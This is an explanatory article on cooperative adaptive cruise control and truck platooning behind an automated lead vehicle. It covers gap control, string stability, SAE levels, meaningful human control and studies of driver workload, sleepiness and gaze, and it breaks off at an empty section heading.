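# Driver supervision in cooperative adaptive cruise control and platooning when the lead vehicle is automated

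## Cooperative cruise control, platoons and levels of automation

Platooning is driving two or more vehicles close together while automatic control links their speeds and sometimes their steering. The first is the lead vehicle and the others are following vehicles. They exchange data about their motion by radio, so they brake almost together and can travel closer than most people would drive by hand. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* (Milanés, Shladover and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1997 run of eight fully automated cars by California PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. Those cars used radio mainly to control speed and magnets in the road mainly to steer.

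In several later projects, a human drove the lead vehicle and automation handled the ones behind. The reverse is also possible, with a person at the wheel of a car that follows an automated lead vehicle. The following car keeps its own distance, but the person may still need to watch the road and step in. The difficulty of this task depends largely on how the car keeps its distance.

### How a car holds its gap

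Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps to a speed that the driver sets, and slows the car when it comes up behind something slower. A radar, a camera or a lidar (a laser rangefinder) measures the distance to the vehicle ahead. The driver also picks a time gap, which is that distance divided by the follower's own speed. The controller then works out one number over and over, which Milanés and colleagues write in this form:

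gap error = measured distance − (own speed × chosen time gap)

A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a chosen gap of 1.1 seconds has a target distance of 27.5 m. If the sensor measures 25 m, the error is −2.5 m and the car slows; if it measures 30 m, the car speeds up a little. The controller also responds to how fast the error is changing, which keeps the car from surging back and forth.

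Time gaps are easier to judge in metres. At 80 km/h a vehicle travels 22.2 m per second, so a 10 m gap is 0.45 seconds. At 70 mph it travels 31.3 m per second, so a 1.1-second gap is about 34 m.

Many studies use "headway" to mean the gap between vehicles. The Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2013) defines headway as the time between the same points on two vehicles, such as front bumper to front bumper, while the gap runs from the rear bumper of one to the front bumper of the next. With a 16-metre truck in front at 80 km/h, the two differ by 0.7 seconds, which is longer than the whole gap in some platoons.

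ACC sensors measure distance and speed difference, but they cannot directly measure how hard the vehicle ahead is braking. The controller has to infer this from changes in the speed difference, so its estimate is late and noisy. *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu, 2014) gives 1.5 seconds as an example of the total delay from sensing to the brakes acting, even for a high-performance car.

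Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) keeps all of this and adds a radio. The vehicle ahead broadcasts its speed, its acceleration and often the commands its own controller has just issued. Commercial truck platoons typically send such messages 10 to 20 times a second, according to Hammerl, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons*. A simple version of the resulting control law appears in *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026):

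own acceleration = α × gap error + β × speed difference + γ × acceleration of the vehicle ahead

The Greek letters are fixed weights that the engineer chooses. The first two terms are feedback, which uses the car's own sensors to correct an existing error. The third is feedforward, which uses information received by radio to act before an error appears. If γ equals one, the follower copies the braking of the vehicle ahead exactly, so that braking drops out of the equation for the gap error. In practice, the match is imperfect because messages arrive late and engines and brakes take time to respond, but the benefit is still large. In the basic form of CACC that Shladover and colleagues describe, the follower can receive a braking command within 100 milliseconds of the moment the vehicle ahead receives it internally, before that vehicle's speed has measurably changed.

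The gap can shrink because the radio removes most of the delay before the following vehicle starts to brake, although it does not improve the brakes themselves. Part of any following distance covers the time when the vehicle ahead is already braking and the one behind is not. At 70 mph, each tenth of a second of that delay requires another 3 m.

Milanés and colleagues fitted CACC to four production Infiniti M56 cars that already had ACC. The factory ACC offered gaps of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds, while the CACC offered 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. The team set the minimum at 0.6 seconds (19 m at 70 mph) based on estimates of the separation needed to avoid a crash in an emergency and on earlier tests of what ordinary drivers would accept. In the PATH data that Shladover and colleagues report, people driving manually spent 35 percent of their normal following time at gaps between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds.

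In the same cars, the CACC had to work through the factory speed controller, which capped braking at 0.28 g, or about 2.7 metres per second squared. A hard stop on a dry road takes two or three times that, so although the system could follow traffic very well, it could not make an emergency stop.

Engineers have since achieved shorter gaps. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) lists the smallest time gaps that research teams have shown on real vehicles: 0.7 seconds with simple controllers on identical vehicles, about 0.25 seconds when the controller also compensates for its own delays, and 0.3 seconds with vehicles of different types. At 80 km/h, 0.25 seconds is under 6 m. Massow and colleagues' own cars kept gaps of less than 3 m, but only while pulling away from a standstill, as at a traffic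 light.

### String stability

A controller that follows one vehicle well can still cause problems in a line of ten. If the lead vehicle brakes gently, the second detects it late and has to brake a little harder. The third detects the slowdown later still and brakes harder again. With 1.5 seconds of delay per vehicle, the fourth in line first detects the slowdown 4.5 seconds after it began.

A line of vehicles is string stable if a change of speed at the front does not grow as it passes down the line. Milanés and colleagues require that the size of each follower's response, divided by the size of the movement of the vehicle directly ahead, be one or less for both slow and quick disturbances.

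They also tested it on a public highway. The first of four cars ran a programmed series of speed changes and the other three followed, once using the factory ACC with a 1.1-second gap and once using CACC with a 0.6-second gap. With ACC, braking of 0.1 g in the first car grew to 0.3 g in the fourth, a ratio of about 1.4 per car, and the fourth car was still accelerating while the first was already slowing down. With CACC, the fourth car braked less hard than the first, even though the gap was roughly half as long. The test used one set of identical cars and one speed profile, with no hard braking, so it demonstrates CACC more than it measures how CACC performs in general. The factory ACC was a fair comparison, though, because Milanés and colleagues describe it as more stable than some other systems on the market.

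Other evidence on ordinary ACC supports this. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) drove seven 2018 car models from two makes for more than 1,200 miles and fitted a mathematical model to each. They found all seven to be string unstable.

Radio communication does not guarantee stability at every gap. In the simulations of *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew down the line at a gap of 0.2 seconds and stayed within bounds at 0.5 seconds. The same paper cites minimum gaps of 0.6 to 1.5 seconds reported by others for stable CACC. Massow and colleagues accept some amplification at their very short distances and limit the number of vehicles in the line.

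Instability in a line of vehicles affects more than the comfort of the person in a following vehicle. The car at the back may have to brake hard because a vehicle several places ahead, out of sight, braked lightly.

### Loose strings and coordinated platoons

The word "platoon" is used for two quite different things. One is a loose string of CACC cars. A driver comes up behind another equipped car, the system closes the gap, and the two are linked. Drivers don't need permission to join, and no vehicle is in charge of the others. Other cars can also cut in. When a car without the system cut in between two of the Infinitis in a test at the 1.1-second setting, the follower's lidar measured a gap of 0.42 seconds. The follower braked until it had restored its following distance, then closed up again when the other car left.

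The other is a coordinated platoon, in which the vehicles have fixed places in an order, one is the designated leader, and there are procedures for joining, leaving and splitting. According to Massow and colleagues, this is much harder to build because vehicles that are out of sight of each other must identify each other reliably, and manufacturers must agree on a common set of protocols. Shladover and colleagues describe the plan for the European SARTRE project (2009 to 2012), in which a truck or bus with a specially trained professional driver would lead fully automated vehicles, heavy ones before light ones. The drivers of the following vehicles had to stay available in case the platoon broke up.

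CACC strings and tightly coupled platoons usually differ in spacing as well. A CACC string keeps a constant time gap, so it stretches as it speeds up. A tightly coupled platoon keeps a constant distance at every speed, and Shladover and colleagues compare its feel to a mechanical linkage. Keeping a constant distance stable normally requires data from the leader as well as the vehicle directly ahead. For this reason, Shladover and colleagues reserve "platoon" for the tightly coupled kind and call the loosely coupled kind a "CACC string".

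Few others use "platoon" so strictly. Milanés and colleagues, including Shladover, call their four CACC cars a platoon, and those cars kept a constant time gap while using data from the first car in the line. The wider sense is more useful here, as long as it is clear in each case whether anything beyond the radio messages coordinates the vehicles. A driver can leave a loose string by braking or changing lanes, but leaving a coordinated platoon involves a procedure, unless the radio link fails first.

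### Why anyone wants to drive this close

One reason to follow closely is to save fuel, because a vehicle in the disturbed air behind another meets less drag. Hammerl and colleagues cite studies of heavy trucks that put the maximum reduction at 25 to 35 percent for a follower and 10 to 15 percent for the leader. They model the reduction as decaying exponentially with distance, with a characteristic length of 8 to 15 m. If the maximum is 30 percent and the characteristic length is 10 m, a follower has 11 percent less drag at 10 m but only 1 percent less at 34 m, the ACC gap from the earlier example. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes at distances that would leave a human driver very little time to react.

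The other reason is road capacity. Shladover and colleagues put the average gap at about 1.4 seconds in manual driving and 0.6 seconds with CACC. Simulations at PATH suggested that a highway lane could carry almost 4,000 vehicles an hour, up from the usual 2,000, if every vehicle had CACC. ACC without the radio had little effect, even when most cars had it.

These two benefits came from different systems. The fuel experiments that Shladover and colleagues reviewed all kept a constant distance between vehicles, while the capacity simulations kept a constant time gap. As of 2014, nobody had shown that the kind of CACC a manufacturer was likely to sell would save fuel, so it is risky to promise both benefits together on that evidence.

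### The SAE levels

How much of the driving a system does is separate from how closely it follows the vehicle ahead. The usual scale for automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering body SAE International and known as J3016. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The April 2021 edition is still current. Its successor is some way off. The project began in August 2023, and the German standards institute DIN lists the new edition as a committee draft in its entry *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

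Levels 1 to 4 are the ones that matter for platoons, and three questions are enough to tell them apart.

| Level | Who controls speed and steering? | Who watches the road? | Who acts when the system fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, driver assistance | The system controls one of them, the driver the other | The driver | The driver, at once and without a request |
| 2, partial automation | The system controls both | The driver | The driver, at once and without a request |
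| 3, conditional automation | The system controls both | The system | The driver, when the system requests it |
| 4, high automation | The system controls both | The system | The system |

At Levels 3 and 4, the answers apply only within the system's operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for.

ACC on its own is Level 1, and so is CACC, however short the gap, because the driver still steers. The Federal Highway Administration adds that the driver remains responsible for spotting situations that might call for evasive action. A car that also steers itself continuously within its lane is at Level 2. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. A car at any level may have it.

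Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that J3016 describes the levels as names for categories, with no ranking intended, but that almost everyone ranks them anyway. The numbering encourages this, and the table shows why it is misleading. Going from Level 1 to Level 2 relieves the driver of steering, but the driver still has to watch the road as before. The big change for the driver comes between Levels 2 and 3. Buyers do not seem to have understood this. Kim and colleagues cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

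A level also applies to one vehicle, and strictly to the feature switched on in that vehicle at that moment, so a Level 4 truck at the front does not make the whole platoon Level 4. The truck's system monitors the road only for the truck. The car behind may receive the truck's braking commands ten times a second and still be at Level 1, with a driver who has to steer and keep watch. The level also stays the same if that driver stops paying attention, because under J3016 someone who neglects the road with ACC switched on still has the role of driver.

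## Who is responsible for what when the lead vehicle drives itself

The duties of a driver following a Level 4 leader depend on the automation in the driver's own vehicle, which may be at any level. A platoon can therefore combine a driverless leader with followers that still need a driver.

Researchers have tested such mixed platoons in simulators. In *Semi-Autonomous Electric Vehicles in Platooning Mode and Their Effects on Travel Time* (Validi, Smirnov and Olaverri-Monreal, 2022), a driverless electric van led a van with a driver, and another driverless van followed. Seventeen people drove the middle van. When a red traffic light split the platoon, a display changed from "connected" to "manual" and a tone sounded. The driver then had to take over, catch up with the leader and restore a gap of about 7 m. The trip took 400 seconds, compared with 508 when people drove the middle van manually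 throughout. The same group extended this work in *Assessing energy consumption in scalable semi-autonomous destination-based E-platoons* (2024), with seven electric vehicles in five platoons. Each platoon had an automated leader, and some of the followers had drivers.

These studies measured travel time and battery use, so they show that the arrangement can work in a simulator but not whether the drivers took over safely. They also show how quickly roles can change, because the driverless van at the back was following a human driver while the person in the middle van drove by hand.

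### Duties at each level

The table applies SAE's definitions to a vehicle following a Level 4 leader. The column on leaving the platoon is an inference that extends the rules in Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues (2022), *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels*, which assume a human in the lead vehicle. That document comes from ENSEMBLE, a European project that developed platooning for trucks of different makes.

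| Follower's level | Who steers? | Who keeps the gap? | Who watches the road? | Who decides to leave? | Who acts when the follower's system fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver | The system, under the driver's supervision | The driver | The driver, at any time | The driver, at once and without a request |
| 2 | The system, under the driver's supervision | The system, under the driver's supervision | The driver | The driver, at any time | The driver, at once and without a request |
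| 3 | The system | The system | The system | The driver, or the system by requesting a takeover | The driver, when the system requests it |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system | The system or the vehicle's operator; an occupant may be able to request it | The system |

At Levels 1 and 2, drivers supervising the gap are responsible for braking if the system brakes too little. ENSEMBLE also expects these drivers to widen the gap or leave the platoon in bad weather, and to check that the system is following the right truck.

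At Level 3, the driver need not watch the road, so the system has to keep driving while the driver prepares to take over. A Level 3 vehicle at platoon distance must therefore handle hard braking by the leader on its own, because a takeover request would come too late at a gap of half a second.

Researchers sometimes label a system Level 3 but ask its driver to supervise it. *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) describes a Level 3 follower behind a Level 4 leader, but it also describes the follower's driver as supervising the system, and the researchers told participants to step in whenever they thought it necessary. That is closer to the duty of a Level 2 driver. The instructions given to a driver are therefore a better guide to the driver's duties than the system's stated automation level.

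The table covers failures in the following vehicle. If the leader fails, its own system has to bring it to a safe stop, and the follower has to respond as it would to any other vehicle stopping ahead. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must judge whether the follower is braking hard enough and brake harder if it isn't.

### ENSEMBLE's two functions

ENSEMBLE originally planned a platoon in which trucks would drive 0.8 seconds apart, about 18 m at 80 km/h, with each driver as the backup if something failed. A preliminary safety analysis put this design in the strictest class of ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. The technology available at the time could not meet its requirements soon enough for a first product.

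Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* that drivers would get used to a system that did all the accelerating and braking. If the system then malfunctioned, for example by losing its brakes, the drivers' average reaction time might rise above 2 seconds. A truck at 80 km/h travels 44 m in 2 seconds. The partners therefore dropped this design and defined two functions instead, which differ mainly in whether the following driver is responsible.

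In the Platooning Support Function, each driver is responsible for driving their own truck. The system keeps the gap and the driver steers, with lane-keeping assistance if the truck has it, so the trucks are at Level 1 or 2. The minimum gap is 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, depending on the make, about the same as for ordinary ACC. The system cannot brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared. ENSEMBLE built this function and tested it with trucks of seven makes near Barcelona in September 2021.

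In the Platooning Autonomous Function, the following trucks drive themselves and may be empty. Anyone in one is a passenger whose only control is a button for leaving the platoon, which works only in the last truck. Simulations suggested that gaps of 0.3 to 1.2 seconds were possible on dry roads, depending on the brakes of each pair of trucks. ENSEMBLE never built this function. Gaps this short require a reliable estimate of how hard each truck and the one ahead can brake, and Mascalchi and colleagues report that no sensor or algorithm could provide one.

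ENSEMBLE allowed either a short gap or a human backup, but not both. This principle is sound and applies equally behind an automated leader, because the follower's driver reacts no faster when the vehicle in front has no driver.

The longer gap alone does not make the support function safe. If two trucks brake equally hard but the second starts 2 seconds late, it needs a 2-second gap to avoid a crash. At 80 km/h, a 1.4-second gap is 13 m too short. The safety case also depends on drivers reacting faster than they would have in the original design, and Mascalchi and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, the radio link can trigger a collision warning before the truck's own sensors detect that the vehicle ahead is slowing. Second, they expect that drivers who know the system brakes only gently will not rely on it to do all the braking. The second reason is a prediction about behaviour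 that only tests with drivers can confirm.

### What the human leader was there to do

The autonomous function still had a person in the first truck, whom Willemsen and colleagues compare to the driver of one long truck. The lead driver chooses the route and follows the traffic rules for the whole platoon, while each following truck is responsible for its own safety. The lead driver's role makes the following trucks simpler. According to Mascalchi and colleagues, they don't have to recognise traffic lights or plan a route, and recognising traffic signs is optional. A truck driving alone at Level 4 has to do all of this, and its planning is more complex because it has no trusted human-driven vehicle to follow.

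ENSEMBLE chose this arrangement because its members thought it would reach the road sooner and cost less than trucks that could drive alone at Level 4. They also saw a security benefit in having at least one person with the cargo. With a Level 4 leader, the expected advantage in time and cost is lost, because the leader's system has to obey the traffic rules and navigate. Someone or something also has to monitor the following trucks, which was part of the lead driver's job.

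The support function is easier to adapt because each driver is already responsible for their own truck, so formal responsibilities do not change when the leader has no driver. In practice the following driver loses several things, but the sources do not measure these losses, and most claims about them are inferences.

Following drivers benefit from a human lead driver's anticipation. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argues that human drivers often know how to act in unclear everyday situations because they can interpret the context and weigh competing considerations. For example, a truck driver may ease off because a car on the slip road looks likely to force its way in, which benefits everyone behind. An automated lead vehicle also predicts the movements of other vehicles, and may do so better than a person in some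 cases, but the driver behind has less basis for guessing what it has detected and how it will respond.

The following driver also has no lead driver to agree manoeuvres with. In ENSEMBLE's autonomous function, a following truck that needs to change lanes sends a request, which the lead driver can accept or refuse. With no lead driver, software or a remote operator would have to answer. Two drivers could also talk to settle less routine matters, such as whether to leave at the next exit because of a closed road. A driver behind an automated leader can do this only if the designers have provided a way.

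Experienced drivers know roughly when other people brake and how hard. An automated leader may brake for an object its sensors have wrongly detected, or slow down earlier than a person would. The follower's system can copy this braking within a fraction of a second. The follower's driver, who has to decide whether the system is responding correctly, may see no reason for the braking.

An automated leader may differ most from a human one when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions. If roadworks have left a road without lane markings, for example, a human driver would normally carry on, but a system that needs the markings may have to stop. ENSEMBLE lists three places for its own driverless trucks to stop in such a case: a parking area, the hard shoulder or, failing those, the lane itself. A driverless leader would presumably have the same choices. If it stopped in its lane, a Level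 1 or 2 driver behind it could find a stationary truck ahead on a road where their own vehicle was working normally. If the leader braked harder than 3.5 metres per second squared, a driver using ENSEMBLE's support function would have to supply the rest of the braking.

### Meaningful human control

A driver can thus be responsible for a vehicle while having little influence over what it does. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) examine this problem in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* using the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use the version by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, in which an automated system causes serious harm but no human can reasonably be held responsible.

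The theory sets two conditions, and a system can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the reasons of the relevant people. These range from a driver's intention to change lanes, through longer-term plans such as a route, to the values of society.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that they may be morally responsible for its effects.

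"System" here includes the people and the road as well as the vehicles. Neither condition requires anyone to hold the wheel, so a fully automated vehicle could meet both. Holding the wheel also doesn't guarantee that a person provides meaningful control.

Calvert and colleagues use two invented cases to show how a platoon can fail. In one, three trucks approach a work zone that closes their lane. The lead driver expects the automation to change lanes, loses confidence at the last moment and swerves into the open lane. The manoeuvre is too sharp for the automation in the following trucks, so it prompts their drivers to take over. The first following truck is about 30 m from the work zone and travelling at 20 m/s, so its driver has 1.5 seconds to react. Both following trucks crash.

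Calvert and colleagues judge that this platoon mostly met the tracking condition, since the trucks were on their route and doing what the people involved generally wanted. It failed the tracing condition because the lead driver had misunderstood the automation, the following drivers could not act in time, and the designers had not built the system for this situation. A person or system controlled each truck at every moment, but at the end control passed to people who could not use it.

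In the other case, five trucks are heading for a seaport. The lead driver takes an early exit to avoid possible road closures. Some of the following drivers notice and steer back to the planned route, but the others follow the leader into a suburb and miss their delivery time. The company blames every driver who arrived late. The lead driver met the tracing condition because they understood that the other trucks would follow. The tracking condition was not met, because the following trucks responded to their drivers' steering but not to the drivers' plan to stay on the original route.

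Both cases have a human leader. The work-zone case would probably be harder to resolve with a Level 4 leader, because there would be no lead driver to hold responsible. The leader's developers or operators would understand it best, but they might know little about the trucks behind it. The following drivers might know their own trucks well but know very little about the leader, so possibly nobody would understand the platoon as a whole. The seaport case has a simpler remedy, whether the leader is human or automated. The leader could announce a change of route in advance, and each follower could check it against its own destination.

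### Objections to the analysis

Since the cases are invented, they show that such failures are possible but not how often they would happen. The work-zone case is also less clear than it first appears. The following trucks had both ACC and lane-keeping assistance, which makes them Level 2, and their drivers had already seen the work zone. Under SAE's definitions, the drivers should have acted without waiting for a request, so they had more than 1.5 seconds. Calvert and colleagues would answer, reasonably, that a formal duty is not enough if the system's design encourages drivers to leave decisions to the leader.

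The theory also probably isn't needed to see what went wrong there. An engineer could reject a 1.5-second takeover just by comparing it with human reaction times, as ENSEMBLE's safety analysis did with its 0.8-second gap. The theory is more useful in the seaport case. Nothing broke, and every driver could have steered away, yet the company's decision to blame them all equally seems unfair. Tracking helps to explain why, since the trucks were designed to follow the leader regardless of the followers' plans.

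It is harder to decide whose reasons the system should track. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review of the subject, notes that tracking is not value neutral, and that the human will behind a system may belong to its designers or to legislators. In the seaport case, the platoon could not follow both the lead driver's new plan and the old one. Calvert and colleagues allow that favouring the leader may be acceptable if the designers deliberately chose this. The theory can be used to identify such conflicts, but not to decide whose reasons should prevail.

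Researchers also have no established way to measure meaningful human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), which Calvert co-wrote, calls the existing methods underdeveloped. The study put 24 people in a simulated car whose automation sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The more the drivers and the automation steered against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. This suggests that researchers can link at least part of the tracking condition to something measurable. But the study did not include a platoon, the participants could not brake or accelerate, and the paper treats its results as preliminary.

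*CARE Drive* (2026) tests the automation without a driver. It checks whether vision language models, AI models that process both images and text, change their decisions consistently when given different human reasons for acting. A similar test could show whether an automated leader takes account of the plans of the people behind it. Testing the tracing condition would still require drivers, because it depends on whether they understand the leader well enough to know when to step in.

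## Supervising the system while the platoon holds together

Drivers at Levels 1 and 2 have to notice when their own vehicle's system makes a mistake, although it works correctly for most of a journey. They watch it keep its distance, sometimes for hours, with a poor view of the road ahead of the lead vehicle.

### What the driver can see

At platoon distances, the back of the vehicle in front fills much of the windscreen. If a truck driver's eyes are 1.5 m behind the front bumper and the truck is 10 m behind a trailer 2.55 m wide, the trailer hides a strip of road about 22 m wide at a distance of 100 m, covering the driver's own lane and the next one. With a gap of 40 m, the strip is about 6 m wide, little more than one lane. A trailer also blocks the view more completely than a car does, because a following driver can often look over a car or through its windows.

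Drivers don't seem to drop back when the vehicle ahead blocks their view. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) cites research that found drivers in ordinary traffic follow vans and trucks more closely than they follow cars. The usual explanation is that they can see less of the traffic ahead.

The driver can still see the leader's brake lights, the traffic alongside, the mirrors and the dashboard. The brake lights show that the leader is slowing, but the driver usually cannot see why.

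Engineers have tried to restore the following driver's view of the road ahead. In *The effect of see-through truck on driver monitoring patterns*, Zhang, Wilschut and colleagues (2018) had 22 professional drivers follow a truck in a simulator, some with the scene ahead projected onto the back of it. Those with the projection spent 10 percent more time monitoring the road. The American company Peloton Technology put live video from the lead truck on a screen in the following cab and gave the two drivers a private radio channel. In the company's *It Takes Two to Platoon*, a driver describes hearing a warning from the lead driver and then checking the video. This is a company's account of its own product, but the order of events is plausible. It matters because a driverless lead truck could send the same video but would need some other way to get the following driver to look at it.

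### Why uneventful watching lowers alertness

Monitoring something that rarely needs a response causes passive fatigue, which psychologists distinguish from the tiredness caused by hard work. The classic evidence is a 1948 experiment in which Norman Mackworth had people watch for faint, irregular signals. Over two hours, the share they missed rose from 16 to 28 percent. In such experiments, detection usually drops most in the first 15 minutes.

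Drivers can lose alertness by becoming sleepy or by turning their attention to something else while wide awake. Older experiments cited in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating alerts, found both. Drivers became more fatigued and looked less at the centre of the road as automation increased, and some people using a Level 2 system took up other tasks as if it were Level 3. George and colleagues write that partial automation can also weaken drivers' sense of responsibility for what the car does, even though the law still holds them accountable.

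Both 2026 papers rely on earlier work for these claims, most of it on cars driving alone. The studies of supervision in platoons date mainly from 2017 to 2023. They are small, and their findings conflict on several points.

### Steering ten metres behind a truck

It would be natural to expect that a driver who no longer has to keep the gap has less to do. One of the larger experiments found the opposite for drivers who still had to steer. Eitrheim, Log and colleagues (2023), in *Driver acceptance of truck platooning*, summarise this experiment, which Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund published in 2017. Twenty-four male truck drivers each made three 45-minute motorway trips in a moving simulator at 82 km/h:

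- **Cruise control:** the driver steered, with no truck close ahead.
- **Partial automation:** the system followed a truck at 10 m, a gap of 0.44 seconds, and the driver steered.
- **Full automation:** the system followed at 10 m and steered as well, so the driver had nothing to do.

Each trip began in light traffic, moved into heavy traffic and ended in heavy traffic with fog. The drives included no failures because the experiment was about ordinary platooning.

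In a study by Hjälmdahl and colleagues, drivers reported the highest workload with partial automation. On the main questionnaire, partial automation was clearly more demanding than full automation, but its difference from cruise control just missed statistical significance. Ratings of time pressure did differ significantly between partial automation and cruise control. An objective test, in which drivers responded to signals at the edge of their vision, found no difference among the three. The paper's claim that all its workload measures agreed is therefore too strong.

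The steering data are more convincing. With partial automation, drivers reversed steering direction about eight more times a minute than with cruise control, and they wandered more within the lane. Hjälmdahl and colleagues suggest that the truck ahead caused this by blocking the drivers' view. People steer by looking well down the road, and earlier research found that steering gets worse when drivers can see 15 m or less ahead.

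Comparing the three conditions gives a rough check of this explanation. Partial and full automation had the same gap, but workload was lower when the system steered, so a short gap alone doesn't make supervision hard work. Drivers steered with both cruise control and partial automation, but they worked harder at steering only with partial automation. The problem seems to be steering with almost no view ahead. If so, it would also affect drivers using CACC at Level 1, since a truck with a 0.6-second gap at 80 km/h is only 13 m behind the one in front.

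### When the system steers as well

Studies of Level 2 driving mostly found low workload. Heikoop's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Driver Psychology during Automated Platooning*, reports a test on British motorways in which nine people with advanced driver training used a Tesla's Autopilot to follow a Jaguar for two drives of about 32 minutes. The cars were about one second apart and had no radio link, so this was ordinary Level 2 car following, not a platoon. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, average workload was 21 percent in the first drive and 16 percent in the second. Average heart rate fell from 71 to 66 beats a minute.

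Those drivers took control nine times between them, four times because Autopilot had failed to anticipate traffic merging into the gap. They still rated their workload as light, and their training and the road probably helped keep it so. Heikoop cites another study of Tesla drivers in which workload ranged from 10 percent for experienced users on an empty motorway to 43 percent for newcomers on a city ring road.

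Following at a long gap can also be tiring on a difficult road. Eitrheim and colleagues followed three professional truck drivers for 380 km through northern Norway in autumn 2020, over steep hills, sharp bends and very narrow stretches. The trucks used ACC to keep gaps of 40 to 60 m, and the drivers steered. Downhill, one driver's truck repeatedly picked up speed, reached its distance limit and then braked, often just before a curve. All three drivers said platooning on such roads took a lot of effort, although they thought it might work well on motorways.

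The studies suggest that the driver's remaining task explains more of their disagreement about workload than the SAE level or the gap does. Workload is low when the system both steers and keeps the gap on an easy road. It rises when the driver has to steer with a blocked view or keep correcting a system that handles the terrain poorly. The gap matters mostly because it affects how much the driver can see. This explanation fits the findings best, but it has not been tested directly because no experiment has varied task, gap and road separately.

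### Sleepiness

Drivers are most likely to become sleepy in the kind of platoon that demands the least work from them. Hjälmdahl and colleagues asked drivers to rate themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Ratings averaged 1.4 points higher with full automation than with cruise control. They were also higher in fog than in light traffic, but only in the two platoon conditions.

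Fog always came last, so nobody can tell whether the fog or the time spent driving caused that rise. Hjälmdahl and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with cruise control. The drivers in the platoon also had the back of a truck in front of them for 45 minutes, and staring at a trailer may be enough to make someone drowsy.

Tests on a real motorway found no such effect. Castritius, Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving*, studied ten professional drivers on the A9 between Munich and Nuremberg. They drove in pairs, and a person always drove the lead truck. According to Eitrheim and colleagues' summary of the same trials, the following truck was at Level 2 and drove 15 or 21 m behind the lead truck. The drivers made 33 platoon trips of about two hours, changing places between trips. For comparison,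 they also made 20 trips alone in a normal truck.

The drivers' sleepiness rose during the trips, but no more in a platoon than when driving alone. The highest average sleepiness rating for any driver was 5.5, after driving alone, and ratings below 7 are not usually a safety concern. The drivers rated their chance of falling asleep in the following truck as "medium" before the tests and between "never" and "low" afterwards.

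There are good reasons not to take this as proof that platooning keeps people awake:

- A researcher sat in the cab, and the drivers wore measuring equipment.
- Traffic and technical faults kept interrupting the platoon, so nobody had a long unbroken spell of watching.
- The drivers knew they were using a prototype. One of them said he had deliberately stayed concentrated because the system was not yet mature.
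- The trips were short by the standards of the job. Another driver expected eight or nine hours to be "definitely" different.

The drivers' duties differed too. Those in the fully automated simulator trips had nothing to do, while the A9 drivers were in a real truck and had to watch the traffic and be ready to take over. The results are therefore compatible. A driver with a real duty and a reason to distrust the system can stay alert for two hours. Even the longest of these studies doesn't establish whether the same driver would stay alert after six months of uneventful trips.

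### Where drivers look

On the A9, Castritius and colleagues also recorded the drivers' eye movements with camera glasses. Drivers in the following truck spent about 90 percent of their viewing time on the road ahead, the same as when driving alone, although the researchers had expected them to look at the road less. Lead drivers spent only about 75 percent of their viewing time on the road, apparently because they kept checking the truck behind them on the display and in the mirrors.

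This result comes from six drivers with complete data and five minutes of each trip. A more basic problem is that from 15 m behind a truck, looking at the "road ahead" mostly means looking at the truck. The eye-tracking shows that the followers faced forward and were not on their phones, but not that they knew what was happening in front of the leader. Castritius and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from it that situation awareness was not reduced.

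The following drivers looked at the display more when the trucks were separating than when they were linking up. In the 30 seconds after decoupling began, they spent 42 percent of the time looking at the display and 55 percent looking at the road, compared with 27 and 70 percent when the trucks were linking up. The lead drivers looked at their displays in much the same way, although they had nothing to do. Castritius and colleagues warn that a platoon is practically blindfolded when both drivers look down at once. An automated leader's sensors would continue to monitor the road, but the following driver, who has to take over, could still be looking down.

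### Noticing things

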